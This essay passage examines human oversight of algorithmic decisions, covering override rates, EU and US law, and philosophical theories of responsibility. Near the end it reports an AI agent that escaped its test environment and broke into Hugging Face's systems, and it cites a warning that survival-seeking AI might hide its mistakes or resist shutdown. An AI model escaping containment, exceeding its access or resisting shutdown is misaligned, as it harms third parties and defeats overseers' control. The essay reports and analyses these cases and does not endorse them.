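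Poland's job centres had several of these problems at once. From 2014 to 2019 they used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

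### What can a rejection rate tell you?

Polish advisers changed the system's category in 0.58% of cases. In Catalonia, where prison staff have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, staff reportedly disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases. Critics cite figures like these as proof that people approve the systems' outputs without properly reviewing them.

They may be right, particularly about Poland, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. If a system were right every time, the ideal rejection rate would be zero. Here are three imaginary offices that each handle 1,000 recommendations and reject six.

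| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, alert staff | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Poor system, passive staff | 200 | 6 | 0 |
| Poor system, staff guessing | 200 | 1 | 5 |

All three would report a rejection rate of 0.6%. A high rate isn't reassuring either, as the bail judges showed.

The rejection rate is much more useful alongside an estimate of how often the system is wrong. Staff correct errors by rejecting recommendations, so the share of errors they correct is at most the rejection rate divided by the error rate. If the Polish algorithm put 10% of people in the wrong category, advisers corrected at most 5.8% of its mistakes. If it was wrong about only 1% of people, they might have corrected as many as 58%. For RisCanvi, if the error rate was 10%, staff corrected at most 32% of the errors.

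To estimate the error rate, an office could take a random sample of cases and have experienced staff decide them without seeing the machine's answer. This works reasonably well for a question like whether someone qualifies for a benefit. It is harder for a prediction such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, because no one can observe what the people kept in prison would have done if released.

If the system is wrong 1% of the time, even a sample of 1,000 cases will contain only about ten mistakes. If staff caught six of them, their true rate of catching errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to over 80%. The office could instead plant errors. Airport security does something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener afterwards. If staff caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the plausible range would shrink to about 50% to 70%. The planted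 errors would need to resemble the system's real mistakes, and the office would have to correct them before anyone acted on them.

The records should also include attempts to reject a recommendation. If a manager talks an adviser out of changing a category, the statistics show an acceptance. They also show an acceptance if the adviser re-enters someone's answers until the program gives the category the adviser wanted, even though the adviser has in effect rejected the program's recommendation. It would also help to record how long staff spent on each case, whether their rejections all went in one direction, and what happened on appeal.

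### Within 1% of the forecast

Employers can penalise people for rejecting an AI system's recommendations without saying so, by setting targets that only those who agree with the system can meet. This allegedly happened at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, with an algorithm called nH Predict. The algorithm forecasts how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital.

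The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. Employees who departed from the forecast risked discipline or losing their jobs. If the 1% target applied to each patient, staff had essentially no room to disagree, since 1% of a 20-day forecast is less than five hours.

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that more than 90% of appealed refusals were overturned. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide for planning care, and that coverage decisions follow the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

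The 90% figure covers only refusals that were appealed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with 9,980 refusals that nobody re-examined. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the overall error rate could be far below 90%. It could also be scandalously high, and we can't tell which from the appeals alone.

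In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, ruling that Medicare law displaced them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. The company had told customers in its own documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

### When a score counts as a decision

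European law has had to deal with staff who can reject a recommendation but rarely do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a human decision, but the right covers only significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

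Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an employer can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying somebody just to press "approve". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, neither company would have had to give the applicant the protections of Article 22.

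Under the ruling, whether people use their right to reject matters more than whether they formally have it. A score can still count as a decision even if it is excellent and the bank has good reasons to follow it. This seems reasonable, since applicants need a way to challenge errors even when the banker was sensible to rely on the score. It also means that telling staff to reject a few more applications, at random if necessary, would be a foolish way to comply. The Court didn't say how much reliance is too much, so companies whose staff disagree with the machine 10% or 20% of the time can't be sure whether its output counts as a decision.

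The EDPS recommends a similar approach as good practice, not as a legal interpretation. It says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should build safeguards as if the system were acting by itself.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems for recruitment, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

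Article 14 covers Sterz and colleagues' conditions of understanding and power well. It does less for self-control, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed planted errors, and being "aware" of automation bias probably won't protect other people much better. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or expressly bans employers from punishing people for disagreeing. A company that never promoted anyone who overrode the system could perhaps still argue that it had given staff an override button and the authority to use it.

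These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

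### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that because the policies assume people can, governments use the promise of oversight to justify algorithms they shouldn't be using at all. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a junior official who was supposed to catch it.

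IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect, and the European Data Protection Supervisor says the system's makers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes. Many oncologists lacked the time or tools to challenge the recommendations, or didn't understand well enough how the system worked. The promise of a doctor's review seems to have made a flawed product look safer than it was.

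Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

The EDPS accepts much of the diagnosis. It warns in its guidance that organisations shouldn't treat human oversight as a safety net for defective systems or use it to deflect accountability, and that organisations relying on people to catch errors can end up testing the software less. But it keeps oversight as one safeguard among several and focuses on making it work by giving reviewers stable employment, enough time, better interfaces and the freedom to override the system without fear of consequences.

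An agency could presumably do both, first proving that a system is good enough to use and then giving staff the conditions they need to catch its remaining errors. Green's objection is strongest where the agency offers oversight instead of that proof, and weaker where staff demonstrably catch errors, as the Allegheny hotline staff did when their scores were faulty. His demand for evidence is useful in either case, since very few offices seem to collect the data that would show whether staff catch errors or simply approve what the system recommends. But an agency could test its overseers in ideal conditions, win approval and then double their workload.

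### The American fight over clinicians

In the United States, the debate has centred on health care, where employers buy the software and also decide who gets disciplined. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. The report opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the AI that sets her shifts.

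In October 2025, U.S. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997). It would require health care employers to let professionals override an AI system's output when they judge it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Employers would also have to train staff in when and how to override the system, and set up a committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers, to review the use of AI at least every three months.

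The bill would prohibit employers from punishing anyone for an override that met these requirements. It defines punishment as including dismissal, a worse schedule, a missed promotion or a poor performance review. Fines could reach $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for a repeat violation. The bill would also protect people who decide what treatment an insurer will cover, so it could apply where employees face targets like those alleged at naviHealth.

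The bill would also restrict the sharing of data about which professionals override the system and how often. This is a sensible protection, because a ranking of "non-compliant" nurses would itself be a penalty. But it might also make it harder to find the nurses whose overrides are worth copying, since researchers could identify the better bail judges only by comparing individuals. Hospitals could still review how well the AI performs, and staff could report outputs that often need overriding.

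The Senate sent the bill to its health committee. California's legislature got further with its own bill, AB 2575, which the California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) sets out the version that the bill's author agreed to in April. That version would bar employers from retaliating against workers "based solely" on their overriding or relying on a clinical AI system, and would let workers who suffered retaliation complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

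People need protection whether they follow a recommendation or reject it. If a nurse can get into trouble only for overriding the system, agreeing is always the safe option. If the nurse can also get into trouble for following bad advice, both choices are risky, and they may choose whichever is easier to defend later, perhaps before a jury. A nurse who is protected either way is freer to do what seems best for the patient.

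AB 2575 would also have required employers to tell staff what each system was for, what data it used, how its makers had tested it and what its known limitations were. It would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that they weren't responsible for harm because a worker had failed to override the system.

National Nurses United's press release after the bill passed, *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, quotes the nurses' president, Sandy Reding, calling nurses "the last line of defense" for patients. Reding said that nurses catch errors every day, and that hospital corporations wanted machines to overrule nurses and nurses to keep quiet about it.

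The opposing coalition included hospitals, insurers and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. Its letter to senators, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), argued that health workers could override a system without review or supervision and ignore potentially life-saving information. A hospital that tried to correct a mistaken override through discipline or peer review could then be liable for retaliation.

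That last objection has some force. Suppose a nurse dismisses an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the patient nearly dies. In the April version, the nurse still had to meet the normal standard of care, so the hospital could say it was disciplining them for bad care. But the bad care was dismissing the alert, so someone would have to decide whether the nurse had good reason to do that. The hospital might prefer to drop the matter rather than argue it before a labour official.

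Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. His message didn't discuss the liability provision.

The federal bill partly avoids this problem, since it protects an override that the professional judged to be appropriate. The Department of Labor, which would handle complaints of retaliation, might need to decide only whether the professional sincerely made that judgement. But this strengthens the hospitals' objection, because a sincere judgement can be terrible, and the bill would protect some people who shouldn't be making those decisions. Deciding whether the override was right takes clinical expertise,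 so a medical or nursing board could do that while the labour office handles the rest of the complaint. That would be slower, but it would meet the governor's stated objection.

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979. From 1 January 2027, the law requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents this as empowering doctors "to make the final call".

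AB 1979 strengthens California clinicians' permission to reject a recommendation, but AB 2575, which would have specifically protected them from punishment for doing so, failed. "Reasonable steps" may be interpreted to include not punishing people who disagree, but a nurse deciding whether to override a system can't count on that. Newsom also signed a law against disciplining or firing workers based solely on an AI system's output. It would do little for this nurse, because a manager could review the case personally and still punish them.

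The unions were fairly pleased overall. Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, and both bills he vetoed concerned health workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Lorena Gonzalez, the labour federation's leader, said there was still work to do on AI in health care.

Some unions are seeking protection through their contracts instead. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh approved a three-year contract in October 2026, less than a month after signalling that they were willing to strike, according to Goldstein's *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (2026). Staffing was the main issue, but the contract also limits AI, which the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) called a first. The health care company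 Kaiser Permanente has agreed with an alliance of unions to give workers a say in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*. Even so, Kaiser nurses who advise patients by phone said in July 2026 that AI and workplace surveillance increasingly threatened their duty of care, according to Johnson's *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs* (2026).

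A contract has some advantages over a statute. Workers can negotiate over the particular software on their ward, and American union contracts usually send disputes to an arbitrator, who can hear from clinicians before deciding whether an override was reasonable. But a contract covers only the staff the union represents, and it expires. The nurses in Pittsburgh will have to bargain again in three years, probably over very different software.

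## Who answers for the outcome when a person could have said no?

If a nurse is free to override an AI system, people can blame the nurse for not overriding it. California's AB 2575 would have stopped hospitals and developers from using that as a defence, but the governor vetoed it. Whether the nurse deserves the blame depends on what makes a person responsible, a question philosophers debated long before computers existed.

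Answering for an outcome can mean explaining it, taking the blame for it or paying for the damage. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, separates answerability (being in a position to explain or justify an action) from accountability (being a fair target for blame or punishment). A bank clerk may be able to explain why the software refused a loan without deserving blame for the refusal, and an insurer can pay for a crash without having done anything wrong. The philosophical arguments are mostly about blame.

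### Could the operator have done otherwise?

According to the principle of alternative possibilities, a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. An operator who can't refuse a machine's recommendation couldn't have done otherwise, so it seems unfair to blame them for the result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives several arguments for the principle. If Kristin deserves blame for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, which implies that she was able not to. Someone facing blame can also ask what they should have done instead, and if nobody has an answer, the blame seems unreasonable.

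But the principle makes having a choice necessary for responsibility, not sufficient. Someone who takes a colleague's lunch after reasonably mistaking it for their own could have left it alone, but we would usually still excuse them. An operator who had good reason to believe a wrong recommendation has a similar excuse. A company therefore can't show that an operator was responsible just by showing that they could have overridden the system.

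It can also be hard to say what a person could have done. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger could have refused in the sense that he controlled his arm, but in another sense he had no option, because any reasonable person would value their life more than their wallet. An employee who could be fired for departing from an algorithm's forecast is in a milder version of the same position. Philosophers also distinguish having a general ability from being able to use it in particular circumstances. Someone stranded in the wilderness without a car knows how to drive but can't do it there. Similarly, the safety driver in Tempe knew how to brake but had no time to do it after the alert.

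### Frankfurt's counterexamples

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. He imagined that Jones decides to do something for his own reasons and is then threatened with something terrible unless he does it. If Jones panics and acts only out of fear, we should excuse him. But if he acts only for his original reasons, he seems just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have made him do it if he hadn't already decided to.

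A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat, so Frankfurt added a character called Black, who wants Jones to do something and can tell what he is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will make him do it anyway, for example by manipulating his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Frankfurt thinks Jones isn't excused by the fact that he couldn't have done otherwise, because that fact played no part in what he did.

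Imagine a benefits officer who dislikes a claimant and gladly accepts an AI system's recommendation to refuse the claim. Unknown to the officer, the button for rejecting the recommendation is broken, so the system would have refused the claim anyway. It would be odd to excuse the officer for that reason.

A defender of the principle can reply that the officer could at least have tried to reject the recommendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar reply to an example from John Locke, in which a man happily stays in a room without knowing that someone has locked the door. He couldn't have left, but he could have decided to leave, so perhaps he is responsible only for deciding to stay. Likewise, the officer may be to blame for choosing to refuse the claim but not for the claimant's loss, which would have happened anyway.

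Black's powers are meant to rule out this reply, because he can control Jones's decision as well as his action. But Black needs some sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign already guarantees the decision, critics doubt that Jones is responsible for it. If it doesn't, Jones could still decide differently. Philosophers have built more elaborate cases to escape this dilemma but still disagree about whether any succeed. The benefits officer is an easier case, since both sides can blame the officer for choosing to accept the recommendation.

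Operators are usually blamed for failing to act, though, and the ability to do otherwise seems to matter more for failures to act. In another example, Bob sees a robbery and decides not to bother calling the police. He doesn't know that every phone in the city is out of order. Bob is to blame for not trying to call, but apparently not for failing to call, because he couldn't have. By the same reasoning, if an operator sees a car heading for a pedestrian and doesn't bother to press a stop button that wouldn't have worked, we can blame them for not trying to stop the car but not for failing to stop it.

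The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza once thought this showed a real difference between actions and omissions, but later withdrew the claim. In their influential alternative to the principle, they argue that responsibility requires "guidance control" rather than "regulative control". Regulative control means having alternatives available. Guidance control means that the action comes from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. In one of their examples, a learner steers right in a car with dual controls. The instructor would have steered right if the learner hadn't, but the learner is responsible for the turn because she guided the car herself.

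This shifts attention from whether the person had a veto to how they came to accept the recommendation. An officer who reads the file and agrees with the machine has guided the decision. An officer who would press "approve" whatever the file contained has not responded to the reasons in it. That may excuse them, unless they are to blame for working that way. We blame drunk drivers for crashes they were too drunk to avoid, because they chose to drink. Similarly, if the officer stopped reading files out of laziness, we can trace responsibility to that choice. If a manager left them only a second or two for each case, we can trace it to the manager.

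### When nobody seems to have enough control

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with some machines there may be nobody to trace responsibility back to. He thinks an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. For example, you are responsible if you burn down your house while using a candle properly, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

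A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting and causing a large financial loss. The operator didn't tell the lift to do that. The manufacturer built it to adapt its behaviour to the building's traffic, and couldn't have predicted that it would strand this passenger. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

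He rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check everything the machine does. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available for every machine, he writes, nobody would need the machine. This is true of a remote clinic but not in general, because a system can also help an expert by saving time or catching things the expert misses. His argument also holds when a system makes far more decisions than people could check.

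The gap also seems smaller if we consider the decision to sell the lift rather than one bad journey. A manufacturer that sells 10,000 lifts and expects each to strand somebody once a year can predict about 10,000 strandings a year, even if it can't say who the victims will be. It could have capped the waiting time. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate matter, though it is probably the one that matters to the stranded executive.

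*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that the word "autonomous" makes it harder to see the human choices behind what an AI system does. Engineers use the word for a system that runs without instructions at each step, while moral philosophers use it for a being that can adopt principles and answer for them. If an "autonomous" AI agent deletes a company's live database, the word can make it sound as if the agent decided for itself, as a person might, even though someone gave it permission to delete databases and someone approved its use.

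### Why a stop button isn't enough

If the problem is that nobody has enough control, we need to know how much would be enough. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where officials often asked only that a person be somewhere "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that this requirement was too loose because the operator may have little time and incomplete information, and may gradually come to accept whatever the system proposes.

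Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory to machines by treating the machine as part of the process through which people act. They set two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts.
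- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the situation were different. One program seemed very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that identified soldiers in a similar way might choose the right target every time in testing and still fail the tracking condition, because its choices wouldn't depend on whether the people in front of it were soldiers.

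A stop button doesn't satisfy the tracking condition, because it responds to being pressed rather than to reasons. It stops the system whether the bookkeeper has spotted a fraud or pressed it by accident. If nobody presses it, the system carries on, however strong the reasons for stopping. It also doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, because a person can stop a system without understanding it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a description of a worker "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", who could be in the loop all day without having meaningful control.

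A stop button can still help. When a bookkeeper understands the payment software, has time to read the invoices and can stop a payment, the bookkeeper and the software together form a system that may respond to the right reasons. But an automatic emergency brake could in principle meet both conditions without a button, if it responded reliably to a person in the road and engineers who understood its limits accepted responsibility for it.

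The system can track the reasons of someone other than its operator. A car that stops at a red light despite an impatient driver may be tracking the reasons of the legislators who wrote the traffic laws. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve terrible goals, as a weapon would if it carried out a cruel commander's wishes. So the theory doesn't settle whose reasons count, and people who accept the same definition can disagree about whether a particular car meets it. Kozlovski adds that tracking reasons can't settle hard choices, like the one between surgery and radiotherapy, in which the reasons don't favour either option.

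Responsibility can also shift between designers and operators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who enters a cockpit without checking whether its systems will let them avoid a collision. If the systems don't, the pilot may be responsible for having failed to check. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them did a bad job, that person may be responsible instead. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that users can check.

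Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn this into a practical rule that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Kozlovski similarly argues that Uber couldn't have met the tracing condition in Tempe just by naming the safety driver as the responsible person. She would also have needed suitable training and a car that made the job feasible.

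### The person nearest the crash

Organisations often name such a person anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly hold a person responsible who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a passage reproduced by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. A newspaper column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and Uber's safety driver.

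The safety driver is a complicated example because she was watching a video instead of the road, so some of the blame seems fair. But blaming one person doesn't reduce the blame others deserve, so the people who switched off the emergency brake could deserve some too.

A person in this position may not even be able to explain what happened. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a hypothetical public employee who ranks job applicants with software that isn't suitable for the post. Her managers encourage her to use it for everything, leave her little time for anything else and haven't trained her to notice its limits. If a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, she can truthfully say that the software seemed the fairest method available. The applicant would learn much more from the managers or the developer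 but may have no right to question them.

Chiodo and colleagues share the worry about scapegoats. They also see a drawback in the kind of interaction they otherwise recommend, in which a person and a machine exchange questions and answers. If someone only accepts or rejects a finished recommendation, their contribution is fairly easy to identify. If a credit officer tells the system which information to use, answers its follow-up questions and steers it towards a decision, it may be impossible to say whose contribution caused a mistake. This is because the officer's answers change what the system asks next, and its questions change how the officer sees the case. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

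They have identified a real difficulty but probably overstated it. A long exchange could have gone in a huge number of ways, but an investigator has to explain only the one that occurred. If there is a full record and the program always responds the same way to the same answers, the investigator could change one answer at a time and see which changes would have altered the result. For 20 yes-or-no answers, that takes 20 reruns. This would be much better than guessing, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because two answers might have caused the mistake together, and the officer might have answered differently if the follow-up questions had changed.

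Simple arrangements also make it easy to hold the wrong person responsible. It was clear who was behind the wheel in Tempe, which is part of the reason she took the blame. A record that a clerk pressed "approve" shows who handled the decision last, but not whether that person had any chance of making a better one. If more involvement gives people real influence, they may bear more responsibility, though it may be harder to divide among them.

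Courts sometimes divide responsibility without knowing who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest British asbestos cases as a model. Workers had breathed in asbestos under several employers and later developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, but doctors couldn't establish whose asbestos had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that each employer who had materially increased the risk was liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure would pay 30% of the damages.

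Parliament changed that rule for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one responsible employer. Suppose a court put 50% of the responsibility for a wrong diagnosis on a developer, 30% on a hospital and 20% on a doctor, and the developer had no money or insurance. A patient owed £100,000 would get £50,000 under the proportional rule but could recover the full sum under Parliament's rule. AI cases lack an obvious equivalent of years of exposure, so a court would need another way to set the percentages.

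### Whom do people blame?

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared control, and the main driver made a mistake that the second failed to correct, participants blamed the machine less.

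This suggests that a manufacturer could reduce the blame its software attracts by having a person supervise it, even if that person can't do so effectively. Awad and colleagues worry that jurors will therefore underreact to faulty software, and suggest that governments may need to regulate the safety of these cars directly. But juries can still blame the manufacturer. In the Key Largo case, the jury put a third of the fault on Tesla even though the driver admitted he wasn't looking at the road.

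In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had a representative sample of 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard treatment, a physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants were less inclined to hold the physician liable for accepting the recommendation than for rejecting it. When it had recommended non-standard treatment, physicians who rejected the recommendation and gave standard treatment gained no similar protection.

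In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), people acting as jurors read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the problem than if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had also missed it, they weren't clearly more likely to side with the radiologist than when no AI was used. Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes tended to make them more lenient toward the radiologist.

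That last result makes sense. Jurors normally see only a case in which dismissing a warning ended badly, so the radiologist looks careless. But if half of the system's warnings are false alarms, a radiologist doing the job properly must dismiss many of them and will sometimes dismiss a correct one.

All these experiments used short written stories, so they can't show what a jury would do after a week of expert evidence. But they give professionals some reason to expect more blame for rejecting a correct recommendation than for accepting a wrong one.

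### How blame can wear away the freedom to refuse

The earlier calculation about penalties assumed that a clerk paid a personal cost for every rejection. Blame usually comes only after something goes wrong. Let *w* again be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *G* the gain from rejecting a wrong one and *L* the loss from rejecting a right one. Suppose a doctor also expects to suffer *B*ₐ in blame after accepting a wrong recommendation, and *B*ᵣ after rejecting a right one. The doctor will reject the recommendation only if

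*w*(*G* + *B*ₐ) > (1 − *w*)(*L* + *B*ᵣ).

If *G* and *L* are both 1 and the two kinds of blame are equal, however severe, the doctor correctly rejects any recommendation that is more than 50% likely to be wrong. But if the blame is 1 for wrongly accepting and 3 for wrongly rejecting, the threshold rises to about 67%, so the doctor will accept a recommendation that is 60% likely to be wrong.

Fear of blame doesn't always lead people to accept an AI's recommendation. If an AI finds nothing on a scan, a radiologist who orders another test anyway risks less blame than one who misses a cancer. Radiologists may therefore reject the AI's all-clear too often and accept too many of its warnings. Both mistakes lead to unnecessary tests and worry for patients.

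An organisation may give an operator a veto so that somebody is accountable, but fear of blame may stop the operator from using it. The veto then does little to improve decisions and gives a weaker justification for blaming the operator. On Frankfurt's distinction, a clerk who accepts a recommendation because it seems right is responsible for accepting it, even if they would have been punished for refusing. A clerk who thinks it is wrong and accepts it only out of fear has at least a partial excuse, depending on how bad the punishment would have been and how much harm they allowed. Frankfurt admits that it will often be very difficult to know which motive someone acted on. Records of attempted rejections would make it easier.

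### Can anyone else answer?

Bonderud's article for IBM, *AI decision-making*, begins with a maxim attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual that a computer "must never make a management decision" because it "can never be held accountable".

The premise still seems right, at least for now. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) points out that an AI system has no career to lose and that the prospect of prison can't deter it. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off after a mistake, but he regards this as repairing a tool, not punishing someone who had a stake in the outcome.

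The conclusion follows only if whatever makes a decision must itself be accountable for it, and we don't generally believe that. A lift decides which floor to visit next, but if it traps someone, we hold the owner, the maintenance company or the manufacturer responsible. It seems enough that some person or organisation answers for each decision, even if a machine makes it. Management decisions may deserve stricter treatment because people can lose their jobs as a result. But that would be a reason for stricter treatment of any decision with high stakes, including a machine's choice of drug dose.

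Following the maxim literally could also make accountability worse. A company could have a computer decide whom to dismiss and pay a manager to sign each letter. The manager would officially have made every decision and would take the blame for the computer's mistakes, as in Elish's crumple zone.

DeBardeleben has a better argument for caution. A scientist tempted to loosen a check so that a failing physics simulation will finish knows that a colleague may find out, and this can deter them before any harm occurs. An AI agent with the same task is under no such pressure. The organisation that runs it may be liable, but liability affects the agent only through the limits and checks that the organisation puts in place beforehand. DeBardeleben also warns against trying to create this pressure by making AI systems care about their own survival, since they might then hide their mistakes or resist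 being switched off.

He illustrates the role of human choices with an incident from July 2026, when an AI agent in an internal OpenAI test escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which no person had individually directed. But OpenAI had told the agent to look for advanced ways to break into software, reduced its tendency to refuse such work and relied on containment that failed. OpenAI is answerable for those choices whether or not anyone could have vetoed each action.

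Designers are often the only people who can explain why a system went wrong and fix it everywhere, but they know less about the place where somebody uses it. The organisation that deploys it decides how much time staff get, what targets they must meet and whether the system is suitable for the job at all. By Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule, it should therefore take more responsibility than the clerk it hurries. The consultant Guy Pearce warns in Bonderud's article that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". That is a real danger if everyone is vaguely responsible for everything, but less so if the hospital answers for staffing, the developer for testing and the doctor for reading the scan.

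Medsker and Virmani note that the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. However, a directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software and doesn't require the victim to prove negligence. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury and property damage but not purely financial losses. It could therefore help someone hurt by a faulty surgical robot but not someone refused a loan by faulty software.

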